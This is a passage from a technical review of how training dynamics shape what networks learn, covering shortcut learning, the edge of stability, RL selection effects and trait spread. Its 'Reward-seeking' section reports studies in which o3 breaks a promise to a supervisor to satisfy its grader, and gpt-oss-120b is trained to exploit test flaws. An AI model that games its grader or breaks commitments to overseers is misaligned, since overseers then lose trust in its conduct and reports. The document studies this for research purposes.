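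Deep linear networks also learn stronger features first. Levine recounts a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in which each component of the task has a strength s and the network's coefficient a for it follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). When the starting weights are small, the coefficients of the strong components grow first. Each component has its own error to reduce, so the network eventually learns the weak ones too. In the two-feature example, by contrast, both features reduce the same error, so the first to grow leaves almost none for the other to reduce.

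### Learning rate and shortcuts in image classifiers

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network learns as well as how fast it learns. The learning rate alone can have a large effect on the solution. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained classifiers on images with an easy shortcut. In Colored MNIST, the task is to recognise a handwritten digit, but its colour also indicates the answer in 97.5% of training images. In Double MNIST, the shortcut is a second, brighter digit. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph with a digit that, for most networks, indicates the right answer 90% of the time.

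The networks trained until they classified every training image correctly. A network can do this by learning the intended feature, or by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Test images in which the shortcut carried no information showed how far each network relied on it. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and the range was often wide:

| Dataset | Network | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
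|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |

In the proposed explanation, networks learn the shortcut first. Large learning rates make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident even about the exceptions, which it gets wrong. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, and the network favours its chosen class by a margin of 1 on every example. The exceptions then contribute about 10% of the loss. If all outputs grow fivefold, the exceptions' share rises to 95%, and most of the gradient pushes the network away from the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues found that the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly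 with test accuracy.

The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a slow drift after the network has fitted the data. Barsbey and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at different points. Cutting it at step 1,000 kept almost all the benefit of the high rate.

These results were not derived or predicted using an SDE, but one comparison is still relevant to it. For ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, varying the batch size changed test accuracy between 68.4% and 90.3%, and varying momentum changed it between 68.4% and 91.2%, much like varying the learning rate. This is encouraging because, in the SDE, reducing the batch size is like raising the learning rate. However, batch size also changes the number of steps per epoch. A better test would change η and B together while keeping η/B fixed. If the SDE captures the effect, reliance on the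 shortcut should stay the same. Running SVAG on Colored MNIST would test this without changing the batch size.

### A shortcut that suppresses a harder rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a shortcut can stop a network from learning a rule it would otherwise learn. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The shortcut is the third number, which matches the correct answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples. A two-layer ReLU network trains on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step.

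The network initially learns the shortcut faster because the third number alone is correlated with the answer. The first two numbers are informative only in combination, so the initial gradient towards the XOR rule is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. Soon the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples with a large margin. The gradients from these examples become exponentially small, so the network learns very little about XOR from them.

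The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. After about log(d)/η steps, the network is almost always right when the shortcut works and almost always wrong when it fails. Without the shortcut, a similar amount of data is enough to learn XOR.

If λ stays constant as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show that the network can learn XOR later. They explain this with a simplified differential equation for a single neuron. The shortcut's weight stops growing when the pull from the ordinary examples balances the push from the exceptions. The XOR weight helps with both groups, so it continues to grow, at the rate

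2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

According to the formula, an XOR weight that starts at 0.01 overtakes the shortcut after about 13/η steps for λ = 0.1, 59/η for λ = 0.01 and 404/η for λ = 0.001. Two runs on the same kind of data can therefore behave differently on the exceptions just because one stopped earlier. In the simulations, the shortcut never disappeared completely, and some neurons continued to follow it while others computed XOR.

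This theoretical prediction doesn't come from a model of noise. The proof works directly with SGD's discrete steps and requires batches so large that each minibatch gradient is close to the average. The simplified equation has no noise term. An SDE with the right drift should show the same effect, and its diffusion would contribute little. The theorem also concerns which rule the network learns first, rather than which of two rules with equal loss it selects, since the shortcut has a higher expected loss than XOR whenever λ is above zero.

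### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

Finite steps can also change what a network learns from different parts of its training data. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network by full-batch gradient descent to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run into two branches. One kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved the learning rate, which doubled the 2/η limit so the sharpness could rise again.

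They tracked four groups of 50 training examples and compared the branches at equal values of ηt. Staying at the edge lowered the loss faster on images pushed far from the opposite class and on ordinary images with the wrong label. It slowed learning on typical images and on images near the boundary between the classes. Gradient flow would predict no difference, because halving η only changes how many steps it takes to cover the same path. The SDE model makes the same prediction, since it reduces to gradient flow when every step uses the full batch.

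The self-stabilization equation explains how a difference can arise. At the edge, the oscillation adds a push of −½σ²∇S to the parameters, where S is the sharpness. This changes a group's loss ℓ at the rate

−½σ²⟨∇ℓ, ∇S⟩,

so a group gains if moving towards lower sharpness also lowers its loss. Kwag and colleagues measured a related quantity, how closely each group's gradient lined up with the direction of greatest curvature. When they moved the unusual images the same distance but in random directions, the alignment collapsed and most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy, whose gradients fade once an example is confidently correct, only the mislabelled images gained.

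The researchers predicted from this mechanism that changing the geometry of the data would change which group benefits, and found this in a second task, telling cats from dogs. Images near the class boundary benefited in the first version of the task, and unusual images benefited in the second, after the researchers moved them further out. Preliminary tests with a single random seed suggested that behaviour on new data changed too. The branch at the edge resisted adversarial changes to boundary images better in the first version and worse in the second. The effect on training examples weakened as the number of classes grew.

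None of these three studies used an SDE to predict its result in advance. Kwag and colleagues came closest, but their equation describes the finite-step effect that the SDE leaves out.

### When the model produces its own training data

The coin game used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The SDE's assumptions fit RL even less well than they fit supervised learning. In supervised learning, the training examples don't depend on the parameters, so L(θ) is a fixed function. In RL, the parameters determine what the model tries, and therefore what data it learns from.

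One can still write an SDE for the simplest case, where every update uses new answers from the current model. The drift then follows the gradient of the expected reward, and Σ depends on the parameters as before. This equation handles rare strategies poorly, however. If the model tries a strategy once in a million answers, and training has 1,000 steps with 100 answers each, then in about 90% of runs the model never tries the strategy and is never rewarded for it. In the SDE, the drift pushes every run slightly towards the strategy. Many practical algorithms also reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model, so the next step no longer depends only on the current parameters.

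When several strategies earn the same reward, their starting probabilities can strongly affect which one training favours. Suppose a model chooses among three answers, with one adjustable score for each. Two are correct, with initial probabilities of 2% and 1%, and the third is wrong. Under noiseless gradient ascent on the expected reward, the more common correct answer grows faster because updates are weighted by how often the model gives each answer. By the time 99% of the model's answers are correct, the more common one is about 50 times as likely as the other, up from twice as likely at the start. A model trained to imitate a fixed dataset containing both answers would instead reproduce their proportions in the data.

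*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a stronger version of this effect in a model of GRPO, an RL algorithm for language models. When the reward signal is reliable enough for learning, the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes rich-get-richer behaviour and uses it to argue that a model's tendencies before RL deserve attention. In both, selection depends on the starting point and doesn't require gradient noise.

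### Reward-seeking

In the coin game, moving the coin during training would separate the two rules. Højmark and colleagues studied a case in which more varied training may not help. A reward-seeking model predicts what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and does that. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. New training tasks don't separate the two models as long as the reward-seeking model predicts the grader's scores correctly.

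To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two. The difference in the copies' later behaviour measures how much the model follows the grader.

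They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. In a coding task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

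The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before training on either set of documents, the late version already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so most of its response came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's favoured coding style over other authorities' also tended to rise during the run. Preferences between two authorities that weren't graders changed comparatively little, so the trend wasn't simply a growing response to any kind of document. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to exploit flaws in its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

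This is good evidence that RL can change which rule a model follows, but not that it always does. In December 2026, the blogger vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL. Højmark and colleagues measured the change after it had happened and did not use an SDE or any other equation to predict it.

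### How traits spread in training

Another line of work tries to predict such changes by tracking behaviour instead of parameters. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w (before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1), and s is 1 for answers that show some trait and 0 for the others, then the average of s changes by

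Cov(w, s)/E[w].

Suppose half of a model's answers earn a reward, and a trait appears in 60% of the rewarded answers and 40% of the others. If one step makes the rewarded answers 10% more likely, the trait's frequency rises from 50% to about 50.5%. The trait can spread without causing the reward, as long as it occurs more often in rewarded answers, just as a gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. In a simulation with a finite set of possible answers, traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, as the equation predicts. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait that selection among answers doesn't explain. Modelling a neural network requires that term because an update on one answer can also change the network's behaviour on other prompts.

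Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and verifies it on several RL set-ups. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With 100 equally common environments, training reinforces a habit only about 1% of the time if the habit works in just one environment, but it can reinforce a general strategy in all of them. The general strategy can therefore become more common than the habit even if it starts out much rarer.

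This kind of theory describes behaviour directly, whereas an SDE describes the parameters, from which behaviour must then be derived. It also doesn't assume small steps or Gaussian noise. But the Price equation is an accounting rule, so it can't predict anything without the covariance between trait and reward. That covariance changes as the model changes, so a value measured early in training may not hold later.

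Exact ties are difficult for trait theories too. If "go right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same actions on every training level, no score based on those actions can distinguish them. A score based on the network's internal activations might, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks some traits this way. But two rules that always earn the same reward give a covariance of zero for each prompt, so selection by reward doesn't favour either. Which rule the network ends up with then depends on the second term of the Price equation, on chance and on how common each rule was at the start.
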